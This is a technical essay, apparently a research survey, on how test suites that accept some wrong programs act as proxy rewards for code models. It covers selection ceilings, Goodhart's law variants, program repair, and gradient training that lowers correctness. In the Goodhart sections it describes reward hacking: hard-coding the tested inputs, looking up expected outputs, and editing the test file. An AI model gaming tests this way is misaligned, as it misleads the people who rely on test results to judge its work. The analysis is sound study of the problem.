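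The policy's correct rate at selection strength t is c(t). At t = 0 the policy is the base model, and larger t means stronger selection.

1. Every correct program has a proxy reward of 1, so its weight is multiplied by e^t. Hence c(t) = c(0) × e^t / Z(t).
2. Taking logarithms, log c(t) = log c(0) + t − log Z(t).
3. Z(t) is the sum of base probability × exp(t × proxy reward) over all programs. Differentiating log Z(t) brings down a factor of the proxy reward in each term, which gives the mean proxy reward of the reweighted policy.
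4. So log c(t) grows at the rate 1 − (mean proxy reward at t).

The mean proxy reward can't exceed 1, so this rate is never negative and correctness never falls. Correctness stops rising when every program the policy writes earns a proxy reward of 1.

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the correct rate rises from 0.20 at t = 0 to 0.37 at t = 1, 0.53 at t = 2 and 0.68 at t = 4. The ceiling is again p / a, or 0.71. As t grows, the policy approaches the base model with all failing programs removed, which is also the result of sampling from the base model until a program passes. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the two methods share this limit, and Dymetman shows that, of all policies whose programs always pass, this one is closest to the base model.

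That last fact explains why the optimum isn't a policy that writes only false accepts, even though that policy would earn the same proxy reward. Removing the failing programs makes each remaining one 1/0.28 times as likely, a divergence of log(1/0.28), or about 1.27. Keeping only the false accepts, which make up 8 per cent of the base model's output, would give a divergence of log(1/0.08), or about 2.53, and therefore a larger penalty.

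Under an all-or-nothing reward, selection multiplies the odds of passing (passes divided by failures) by e^t. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats training as a series of such reweightings, each starting from the previous policy, so the log-odds increase at each step.

The proof also covers partial credit, because it uses only the fact that correct programs earn the highest possible reward. The four-test suite gives programs A, B and C partial credit of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. If the base model writes them 10, 60 and 30 per cent of the time, the share of A rises to 28 per cent at t = 4 and 66 per cent at t = 10, and approaches 100 per cent as t grows. This reward is hackable, but reweighting never moves the policy from A towards B, because A's weight always grows faster than B's.

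All this assumes that the policy can take any form. A neural network can't match every distribution over programs, and Dymetman warns that a weak penalty may then favour a policy that concentrates on a few passing outputs. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of the five possible outputs pass. One policy passes 93 per cent of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions among the passing outputs. Another passes 98 per cent of the time but puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

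Dymetman's example doesn't separate passing from correct, but we can do so by supposing that the favoured output is a false accept and the other two passing outputs are correct. The base model is then correct 32 per cent of the time, the first candidate about 60 per cent, and the second only 10 per cent. So the guarantee applies to exact reweighting, and gradient training, which adjusts a network's shared weights, has to be analysed separately.

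### How false rejects break the result

Step 1 of the proof fails if some correct program earns less than 1. Suppose half of a base model's programs are correct, and the tests accept a fifth of the correct programs and three fifths of the wrong ones. Then 10 per cent of the model's programs are correct ones that pass and 30 per cent are false accepts. Strong selection keeps only the programs that pass, so correctness falls from 50 to 25 per cent.

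Under an all-or-nothing reward, the correct rate still rises with t despite a few false rejects, as long as the tests accept a larger share of the correct programs than of the wrong ones. In the last example, they accept 20 per cent of the correct programs and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so selection would help only if they accepted more than 60 per cent of the correct ones. The correct rate is most likely to fall on tasks whose tests require a name or message that the task doesn't state, because almost no correct program passes them.

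Filtering a single attempt with a one-sided suite never discards a correct program, but a filter that makes false rejections can. Iyengar examined patches for SWE-bench Verified that a language model had rated, and found that with one attempt per issue, discarding patches rated below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent. With more attempts, a strict threshold became worthwhile.

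When a model can keep trying, false accepts usually do more damage than false rejects. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a limited number of attempts among many problems. Using a related model's past results to choose which problem to try next raised the share of the hardest problems solved from 14 to 27 per cent. The gain remained when the checker rejected 20 per cent of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5 per cent of wrong ones.

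The formula shows why such a small rate matters on hard problems. Suppose a model is correct on 1 per cent of its attempts. If the checker rejects a fifth of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model needs 125 attempts on average, instead of 100, to get an answer accepted, but every accepted answer is correct. If the checker accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, only about 17 per cent of accepted answers are correct, however many attempts the model makes.

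### Why weaker models have lower ceilings

Stroebl and colleagues measured these ceilings on HumanEval and MBPP. They selected programs with the original tests and judged them with the EvalPlus suites. They had at least 200 programs from each model for each HumanEval task, and at least 50 for each MBPP task.

Stroebl and colleagues' setting is one-sided partly because of the tasks they removed. They dropped 14 HumanEval tasks and 29 MBPP tasks on which some program passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, which would have counted as a false reject. They also dropped 28 MBPP tasks on which the extended tests rejected every program, from any model, that had passed the original tests, because the extended tests were most likely faulty. They report that restoring the tasks with apparent false rejects made no significant difference.

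The ceilings rose almost linearly with the models' single-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. The relationship became stronger when Stroebl and colleagues kept only the tasks on which less than 90 per cent of passing programs were correct (70 of the 150 remaining HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 from MBPP).

One typical false accept, written for HumanEval's task of returning only the positive numbers in a list, also rounded each number down to an integer. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other false accepts failed on unusual inputs or ran too slowly on large ones. Among programs written to a requested style, false accepts followed naming and commenting rules less often than correct programs did.

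The extended tests sometimes reject programs that aren't clearly wrong. One HumanEval program failed because it raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and Stroebl and colleagues note that many of the tasks leave such cases ambiguous. They expect this to affect strong and weak models equally, but didn't test it. An audit of extended tests for MBPP found that about half of the rejected programs weren't wrong, so the true ceilings on MBPP may be noticeably higher.

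Iyengar's results at first seem to contradict the finding about weaker models. Using the same HumanEval programs, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the ranking by this rate almost exactly matched the ranking by accuracy. So a wrong program is more likely to pass the tests if it comes from a stronger model, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

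The two results use different denominators. Iyengar's rate is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, and Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. The formula for precision connects them:

(correct passing programs) / (wrong passing programs) = p / (f(1 − p)).

Suppose the weak model is correct 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 87 per cent. With Iyengar's values of f, 88 per cent of the weak model's passing programs are correct, and 96 per cent of the strong model's. The strong model has a higher ceiling, even though its f is 20 times higher, because it writes far fewer wrong programs.

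This also means nobody can measure f once and reuse it for the next model. For reward models, which give a score instead of a verdict, Iyengar could remove the difference between a strong and a weak generator by adjusting the score needed to pass, but a pass/fail suite has no passing score to adjust.

### When a wrong answer has a cost

So far a false accept has scored the same as no answer. In practice it may be worse, since someone might install the program. Let a correct program score 1, a false accept score −k, and no answer score 0.

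On a single task, this doesn't lead to a best finite number of attempts. The expected value is the chance that some program passes times the average value of a passing program, and that average doesn't depend on N. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the average is positive if k is below 2.5, so the model should keep trying until a program passes. If k is above 2.5, the average is negative and the model shouldn't try at all.

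Across tasks of mixed difficulty, a finite limit can be best. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58 per cent of the total, and an attempt at one is correct 87 per cent of the time. On hard tasks an attempt is correct 13 per cent of the time. On both, a quarter of wrong programs pass. From these values we can calculate what happens at each attempt, as a share of all tasks:

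| Attempt | First pass is a correct program | First pass is a false accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong than right, because nearly all the tasks that get that far are hard. The model itself doesn't get worse. The chance that a task is easy drops from 58 to 17 per cent after one failed attempt, and to 3 per cent after two. On hard tasks, only 37 per cent of passing programs are correct, compared with 96 per cent on easy ones.

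The best limit is therefore three attempts if the penalty for a false accept is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. If the penalty is more than about 5.1, the model shouldn't attempt any task. If there is no penalty, more attempts always help, and the share of tasks with a correct answer rises from 56 towards 72 per cent. Meanwhile, the overall precision (the share of accepted programs that are correct) falls from 84 to 72 per cent, even though it stays the same on every task.

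The measured curves follow the same pattern. Stroebl and colleagues took 200 stored programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average reward for each limit on attempts up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the average reward peaked at a limit of five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. Precision fell sharply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. They found no explanation for the difference.

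How heavily to penalise a wrong program depends on its use. In software that handles passwords, the harm from a subtle bug may far outweigh the time a correct program saves, while a wrong program does little harm to a programmer who will check the result anyway. A system that could recognise hard tasks in advance would also do better than one with the same limit on attempts for every task, because it could keep trying on the easy tasks and skip the hard ones.

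### Verifiers that give a score

A test suite is a special case of a verifier, a checker that scores outputs. Many verifiers don't give a simple pass or fail. For example, a language model might grade answers from 0 to 10, and the user chooses the lowest score to accept. Raising this threshold removes wrong answers but usually also some correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves.

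Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the accuracy of rejection sampling and best-of-N depends only on this curve and on the model's accuracy without selection. Rejection sampling draws answers until one reaches the threshold, while best-of-N draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. As the number of draws grows, both approach the same accuracy ceiling, which is set by the slope of the curve near the origin, where the threshold is so strict that almost no answers pass.

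Accepting only programs that pass every test in a one-sided suite lets through all the correct programs and a share f of the wrong ones. The only way to be stricter is to discard some passing programs at random, which removes correct and wrong ones in equal proportion. The suite's curve is therefore a straight line from the origin with slope 1/f, followed by a flat stretch. Substituting this slope into Dorner and colleagues' ceiling formula gives p / a.

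That shape also means best-of-N can't reduce correctness. Dorner and colleagues show that accuracy can fall as N grows only if the curve bends upwards somewhere, and a one-sided suite's curve never does. This holds with partial credit too, since every correct program gets the top score. By contrast, the suite that accepted 20 per cent of correct programs and 60 per cent of wrong ones has a curve that bends upwards, and selecting on it lowered correctness.

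When both methods use the same average number of draws, rejection sampling does at least as well on curves like this. With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, drawing until a program passes takes 3.6 draws on average and returns a correct program 71 per cent of the time. Always drawing four and returning one that passes succeeds only 52 per cent of the time, because sometimes none of the four passes, and at other times it wastes draws after one has already passed.

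To test the theory, Dorner and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few school-level maths questions and had other language models grade them. The predicted accuracies closely matched the measured ones. On one question, best-of-N gave nearly the same accuracy with different graders for up to three draws, after which the results diverged. They prove that this can happen in general, so someone who has seen accuracy only for small N and doesn't know the curve can't tell whether accuracy will eventually reach 100 per cent or fall to zero.

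For a single task with all-or-nothing, one-sided tests, the accuracies with one and two attempts are enough to predict the ceiling. The formula gives an accuracy of p with one attempt and p(2 − a) with two, so dividing the second by the first gives 2 − a. In the example, the accuracies are 0.2 and 0.344, their ratio is 1.72, and a is 0.28. The ceiling is therefore 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71.

Averages over many tasks don't allow this. If a model passes a task once in 10,000 attempts, the task has almost no effect on accuracy at one or two attempts. With unlimited attempts, the task counts as much as any other, and its passing programs might all be correct or all be wrong.

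Variation in difficulty between problems also slows progress. Iyengar points out that Llama 3 8B solves problems in one maths benchmark 27 per cent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96 per cent of the time. The real figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### How well the formula predicts real results

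*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested the idea of a ceiling using 144 pairs of models, in which one model solved problems and the other judged the answers. The researchers used a single round of judging to estimate each pair's long-run gain, then let the solver retry until the judge approved an answer. The estimates matched the actual gains much better when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three. This is expected from the formula, since the model in the running example is still well below its ceiling after three attempts.

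Iyengar estimated how difficulty varies from a small number of labelled attempts per task, then used the formula to predict success with far more attempts. The usual alternative is to fit a power law, which rises without a ceiling. With a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers, the power law's predictions beyond the labelled sample were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, and the formula's by 1.9.

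With real tests, the formula's advantage over the power law was much smaller. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, on the public tests shown to contestants and on the full set. The average error was 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. On HumanEval, the errors were 1.7 and 2.1. The CodeContests result fits the theory, because on most tasks the public tests accepted no wrong programs. The ceiling on those tasks is therefore 100 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from having no ceiling.

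### What happened in automatic program repair

Software engineers encountered these limits years before language models wrote patches. A "generate-and-validate" repair system takes a program with a known bug, tries many small edits, and keeps one that makes all the tests pass. Researchers call such a patch "plausible", whether or not it is correct.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches reported for three of these systems, GenProg, RSRepair and AE. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most didn't pass the tests and had been accepted because of errors in the software that evaluated them.

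After Qi and colleagues fixed the evaluation, the three systems still produced many more plausible patches than correct ones. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality from the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only delete functionality. It found at least as many correct patches as the other three systems.

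Long and Rinard's *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) reports results for 69 real bugs in eight large open-source programs. GenProg and RSRepair each produced a correct patch for one bug, and AE and Kali each did so for two. To find out why, Long and Rinard studied the sets of possible patches that two newer systems, SPR and Prophet, search, and tried 16 versions of these sets for each bug.

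Correct patches were very rare. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the sets contained one, and for another 15, no set contained more than one. The most for any bug was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times.

In the formula, p is zero for the 45 bugs, so the ceiling is zero too. More searching can't make the result less correct, but it makes the system more likely to return a wrong patch instead of nothing. For a bug with one correct patch and 300 wrong ones that pass, a random passing patch is correct about 0.3 per cent of the time. GenProg, RSRepair and AE searched no better than at random, according to Long and Rinard, so they had little chance of returning the correct patch for such a bug.

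Better tests helped. PHP's test suite has at least ten times as many tests as any other program's, and for PHP bugs, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones only by tens to one. For three of those bugs, every passing patch was correct.

A better search order also helped. SPR tries patches in an order that its designers worked out by hand, while Prophet learns its order from successful patches written by people. In their standard form, both systems had a correct patch available for 19 bugs. The first patch to pass was correct for 11 of these with SPR and 15 with Prophet, although both used the same tests as before. A language model's probabilities now serve the same purpose as this ordering. On SWE-bench Verified, the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues rejected about a fifth of passing patches. Precision there is far above 0.3 per cent mainly because the models rarely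 propose the kinds of patch that a random search tries first.

By contrast, SPR and Prophet often found correct patches for fewer bugs when given more kinds of edit to try, even though the larger sets of edits contained correct patches for more bugs. The extra candidates took time to test, and more wrong patches passed before the system reached a correct one. This is consistent with the result that selection never lowers correctness, which applies only to a fixed base policy. Enlarging the set of edits changes the base policy, and with it the ceiling.

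## Which forms of Goodhart's law apply to one-sided errors?

When a one-sided suite only selects among a fixed model's programs, Goodhart's law applies in a mild form. Some passing programs are wrong, so the proxy reward is too high, but stronger selection doesn't make the result worse. The more harmful forms require the model to change what it writes, or someone to interfere with the tests. In most mathematical accounts of those forms, errors can make a bad output score higher than every good one, whereas a one-sided suite can at most give a wrong program the same score as a correct one.

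In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version specifies what collapses or how far, so later authors have formalised the law in different ways.

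Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models to imitate a larger "gold" model that stood in for human judges. As they optimised harder against one of these reward models, the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern associated with Goodhart's law in work on language models.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reproduced this curve with a learned verifier. The true reward peaked when the verifier chose the best of about 512 outputs and dropped to 0.10 with 2,048. With a verifier that executes the outputs, the true reward rose steadily to 0.83. With a one-sided suite, the true reward should also never fall as the number of outputs grows, though false accepts lower the maximum it can reach.

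### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high proxy reward also selects for errors that inflate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player usually isn't the best.

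Ordinary false accepts, such as the maximum function that fails on all-negative lists, fit this description. In the running example, 20 per cent of the model's programs are correct and 8 per cent are false accepts, so a passing program has a proxy reward of 1 but an expected true reward of 0.71. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model instead adds normally distributed noise to the goal, whatever the goal's value, and higher scores come with larger expected errors. A one-sided suite never rejects a correct program and has only one passing score, so the expected error of a passing program stays at 0.29 however strong the selection.

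**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is an instrument that underestimates wind speeds above its design limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the equivalent for learned evaluators, where strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

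An all-or-nothing suite has no extreme scores, so selecting among a fixed model's programs can't literally cause this failure. Training can cause something similar by leading the model to write unfamiliar kinds of program. Suppose the 71 per cent precision was measured on a model that wrote ordinary solutions. If training teaches the model to write special cases for the tested inputs, that figure is weak evidence of the suite's precision on the new programs, even though they get the same score as before.

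**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. A correct program passes because it gives the right outputs on the tested inputs. A program that looks up the expected outputs in a table gives the same outputs without being correct, which Manheim and Garrabrant call intervening on an intermediary. Editing the test file changes the result directly, but this case fits one-sided errors less well because a suite that a model can edit is no longer a fixed set of valid tests.

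**Adversarial Goodhart** involves a second agent with its own goals. In the "cobra effect", the reward itself creates the bad incentive. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Training a model to pass tests can create a bad incentive in the same way, but false accepts don't require a model to have goals, since a careless choice of starting value is enough to produce Program B.

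A clearer adversary is someone who wants a wrong program accepted, as in Rajan's experiment with deliberately wrong patches. The result that selection never lowers correctness doesn't protect against this adversary, because it only compares the selected programs with the candidates, and the adversary can make sure every candidate is wrong.

### Why large errors matter more than frequent ones

Several papers model the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and study the outputs with the highest proxy rewards. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep only the top share of outputs by proxy reward and shrink that share towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak if the correlation between proxy and true reward among the remaining outputs goes to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

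The outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. In one case, the goal's value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. As selection gets stronger, the goal's average value rises and then levels off. If the error instead follows a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the average rises and then falls back to what it was without selection.

The exponential case looks like a one-sided suite. In the example, the top half contains every passing program and some rejected ones, and 40 per cent of it is correct. Keeping only the passing programs, which are the top 28 per cent, raises this to 71 per cent. Selecting a smaller share means choosing among tied programs, so the average stays at 71 per cent.

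The resemblance doesn't follow from their theorem, which assumes that the error has a continuous distribution and is independent of the goal. A one-sided suite makes errors only on wrong programs. The error and the true reward are therefore never both 1, their product always averages zero, and their covariance is

0 − c × w = −cw.

This is −0.016 in the example. It is zero only if the policy writes no correct programs or no false accepts.

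*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies training with a KL penalty on distance from the base model. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The paper shows that, with such errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and doing no better on the true reward. The policy produces outputs with a proxy reward above t with probability about k/t. This adds about k to the average proxy reward, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

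This can't happen with a test suite, because no reward exceeds 1. By Pinsker's inequality, changing the probability of any event by δ requires a KL divergence of at least 2δ². If a policy has a KL divergence of 0.02 from the base model, its pass rate and correct rate can therefore each differ from the base model's by at most ten percentage points.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are independent and light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without bound. They warn that this can fail when errors depend on the true reward. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed and only middling outputs have errors, which average zero but vary widely. The highest proxy rewards then go to middling outputs with large positive errors, so the true reward approaches a finite limit. The paper gives this limit as 0,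 though a direct calculation gives 1.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent in two cases. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, stronger selection still pushes the goal up without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when the goal is small, strong selection drives the goal to its minimum.

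A one-sided suite has the same unfavourable dependence, since its errors fall only on programs with a true reward of 0. The size of the error prevents the collapse, because a false accept earns 1, the same as a correct program. If false accepts earned 1.01 instead, selecting the top-scoring programs would leave only false accepts, and correctness would fall from 20 per cent to zero. No error would exceed 1.01, so light tails or a bounded reward don't guarantee a good outcome. Correct programs also need to score at least as high as any wrong one.

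### What the 2025 definitions imply for a pass/fail proxy

Majka and El-Mhamdi consider only outputs with a proxy reward above a threshold, and define four outcomes by what happens to these outputs as the threshold approaches its maximum. For a pass/fail proxy, any threshold of at least 0 and below 1 keeps exactly the passing programs. The average true reward of these programs is the precision, 71 per cent in the example.

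| Outcome | Correlation among remaining outputs | Average goal among remaining outputs | Does the example fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | reaches its maximum | no |
| Benign | goes to zero | reaches its maximum | no |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some bound short of the maximum | in words, but not formally |
| Strong | no condition | goes to its minimum | no |

The verbal definition of the weak form describes a one-sided suite well, but the formal version requires the bound to be a value that the goal can take. The only such value below 1 is 0, and an average of 0.71 isn't below 0. Allowing any number below the maximum as the bound would fix this.

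Even a perfect suite fits neither of the first two rows. All passing programs have the same proxy reward, so the correlation between proxy and true reward among them is undefined (0/0).

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the tail-based results to argue that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization starts to do harm. Selection with a one-sided suite is an exception because it has no such point. But this exception depends on narrow conditions that Maier and colleagues expect real objectives to violate, and many audited suites violate them by rejecting correct programs.

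### Correlation as a warning sign

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) propose tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward during training to detect whether a model is exploiting its tests. They expect the correlation to be near 1 when the reward is healthy and to drift to zero or below when the model is exploiting it.

They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions, with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. The correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.02. Accuracy fell from 50 to 7.2 per cent, mainly because the trained model rarely gave a properly formatted answer before reaching the length limit. The low correlation was informative here because the proxy didn't depend on whether the answer was right.

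For a one-sided suite, the same statistic can raise a false alarm. Let a = c + w be the pass rate. The covariance of the two rewards is c(1 − a), and their variances are c(1 − c) and a(1 − a). Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives

correlation = √(c(1 − a) / (a(1 − c))).

Here is what happens to it as we select more strongly from the example model on a single task:

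| Correct | False accepts | Rejected | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 72% | 71% | 0.80 |
| 53% | 21% | 26% | 71% | 0.63 |
| 70% | 28% | 2% | 71% | 0.22 |

Correctness more than triples while the correlation falls by almost three quarters. The correlation measures how well the test results separate correct programs from wrong ones among the model's current outputs. Selection removes wrong programs that fail the tests, so most of the wrong programs that remain pass them.

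Under exact reweighting, the covariance c(1 − a) is also how fast the correct rate rises as selection strengthens. When the covariance approaches zero because almost every program passes, further selection can barely raise the correct rate, but selection has not lowered it.

The squared correlation equals the odds of being correct, c/(1 − c), divided by the odds of passing, a/(1 − a). In a strict reversal, correctness falls while the pass rate rises, so the correlation must fall. Many improvements also lower it. If the example model instead ended up with 10 per cent correct programs, 88 per cent false accepts and 2 per cent rejected, its correlation would be about 0.05. On a training chart, that would look much like the 0.22 of the model that is correct 70 per cent of the time.

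El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest that, when errors are heavy-tailed, keeping a smaller share of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the initial correlation. With ρ = 0.80, this threshold is about 75 per cent. Following that advice here would mean keeping many programs known to be wrong, even though keeping only the 28 per cent that pass raises correctness from 20 to 71 per cent.

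The formula for a one-sided suite can't produce a negative correlation, so a negative correlation means, apart from sampling error, that the tests reject some correct programs. For example, if half of a model's programs are correct, and the tests accept a fifth of the correct ones and three fifths of the wrong ones, the correlation is about −0.41.

Calculating any of these correlations requires judging whether each program in a sample is correct. Those judgments directly give the fraction of programs that are correct and the precision, which together show whether the model is improving or deteriorating.

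### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the rise-then-fall curve geometrically. It represents each policy by its visit counts, which for a single task are the probabilities of writing each program. The possible policies form a shape with flat faces, and the expected proxy and true rewards each change at a constant rate along any straight line through it.

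Steepest ascent moves a policy in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises at first. When the path hits a face of the shape, it turns and continues along that face. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true reward starts to fall.

In small simulated environments with randomly drawn rewards, Karwowski and colleagues found such a drop in 19.3 per cent of experiments.

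With one correct program, one false accept and one rejected program, the possible probability distributions form a triangle, and the angle between the rewards for correctness and for passing the tests is 60 degrees. If the programs start with probabilities of 20, 8 and 72 per cent, steepest ascent on the test reward adds equal amounts to the two that pass until the rejected program has none. The result is 56 per cent correct and 44 per cent false accepts. Precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, falls from 71 to 56 per cent, but the probability of a correct program rises throughout. It does so for any number of programs, because every passing program gains the same amount of probability.

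The true reward can fall if some of these policies are unavailable, for instance because a network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose the only options are mixtures of three policies:

- one that always fails
- one that is correct 60 per cent of the time and otherwise fails
- one that is correct 10 per cent of the time and otherwise writes false accepts.

From the same starting point, steepest ascent first raises correctness from 20 to about 43 per cent. It then reaches the edge between the second and third policies and follows that edge to the third. Along the edge, the pass rate rises from 74 to 100 per cent while correctness falls to 10 per cent. The suite has no false rejects at any stage.

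Karwowski and colleagues propose a stopping rule to prevent such falls. The rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. It stops training when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the largest possible gain. With θ = 60 degrees, the cut-off is 0.87 of the largest possible gain. In the example, the gain equals the largest possible on the first stretch and drops to 0.44 of it on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, where correctness is highest.

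The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it gave up an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It would probably be too cautious for most test suites. The cosine of the angle equals the correlation for a policy that picks uniformly from all possible programs. If there are 300 false accepts for each correct program and nearly all other programs fail, the angle is about 87 degrees and the cut-off is above 0.998. Training would then stop at almost the first bend in its path, even a harmless one.

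### Falling below the base policy

Exact selection with a one-sided suite never leaves a policy less correct than the base policy, so it never counts as reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

A proxy is called hackable if at least one policy that maximises it is worse than the base policy. By this definition, a one-sided suite is hackable whenever the base policy sometimes writes correct programs and the available policies include one that always writes wrong programs the suite accepts. That policy earns the highest possible proxy reward but never writes a correct program.

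Their main theorem is more useful than this verdict, because it can distinguish between policies with the same pass rate. It uses the χ² divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of how many times likelier each output has become, minus 1. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

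where each σ is the standard deviation of a reward under the base policy.

For the example model, r is 0.80. Two policies that both pass every time give very different results:

| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in correct rate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all passing programs in proportion | 2.57 | at least +32 points | +51 points |
| Keeps only the false accepts | 11.5 | no worse than −21 points | −20 points |

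The bound is positive for any policy that always passes and has a χ² below 7.2, so such a policy must be correct more often than the base model. The limit is exact in this example, since a policy with 20 per cent correct programs and 80 per cent false accepts, with the programs within each class kept in their original proportions, has a χ² of 7.2 and is correct only as often as the base model.

To use the theorem, someone has to audit the base model's programs to estimate r, and the trained model's χ² has to be small enough. Sample estimates of χ² can be unreliable, because most of the total can come from a few programs that were very rare under the base model.

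## Can training against such a test suite make programs less correct?

Training against such a test suite can make a model write correct programs less often, even though every correct program passes. This can happen with just one task and three programs. Selecting among a fixed model's outputs can't lower the rate of correct programs, because it multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. Ordinary gradient training favours passing programs that the model already writes often, so a common wrong program that passes can become more likely while a rare correct one becomes less likely.

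In experiments on language models, training with false accepts has reduced accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly all of it. The reduction depends mainly on whether the model can find a way to pass with wrong answers that also works on other tasks.

### The smallest case

Suppose a model writes a correct program 5 per cent of the time, a wrong program that passes the tests 60 per cent of the time, and a program that fails them 35 per cent of the time. Its pass rate is 0.65. The model stores one number, called a logit, for each program. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

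Plain policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to that logit's effect on the expected proxy reward. For softmax, this works out as the program's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the mean reward:

- correct program: 0.05 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.0175
- false accept: 0.60 × (1 − 0.65) = 0.21
- rejected program: 0.35 × (0 − 0.65) = −0.2275

The correct program's logit goes up, but its probability doesn't, because softmax divides by a total that is growing too. The logarithm of a program's probability changes at the rate of its own logit minus the average rate of all the logits, weighted by probability. That average is

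0.05 × 0.0175 + 0.60 × 0.21 + 0.35 × (−0.2275) = 0.0473,

so the logarithm of the correct rate changes at a rate of 0.0175 − 0.0473 = −0.0298. Meanwhile the pass rate rises at a rate of 0.096. Even a very short stretch of training therefore moves the model to a policy with a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward.

We can also follow the path further. The quantity e^(−logit) falls at the same rate for every passing program, so the difference between any two of them stays fixed. The sum of the logits stays fixed as well. Together these two facts determine the probabilities at any pass rate:

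| Pass rate | Correct | False accept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.0% | 60% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 87% | 3.8% |
| 99% | 1.2% | 98% | 1.2% |

With unlimited training, the rate of correct programs approaches zero. GRPO follows the same path on a single task, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes only the speed.

### Why the likelier program wins

Training reinforces a program only when the model writes it. In 100 attempts, the model above writes the false accept about 60 times and the correct program 5 times. Both programs earn the same score each time, but training reinforces the false accept about 12 times as often.

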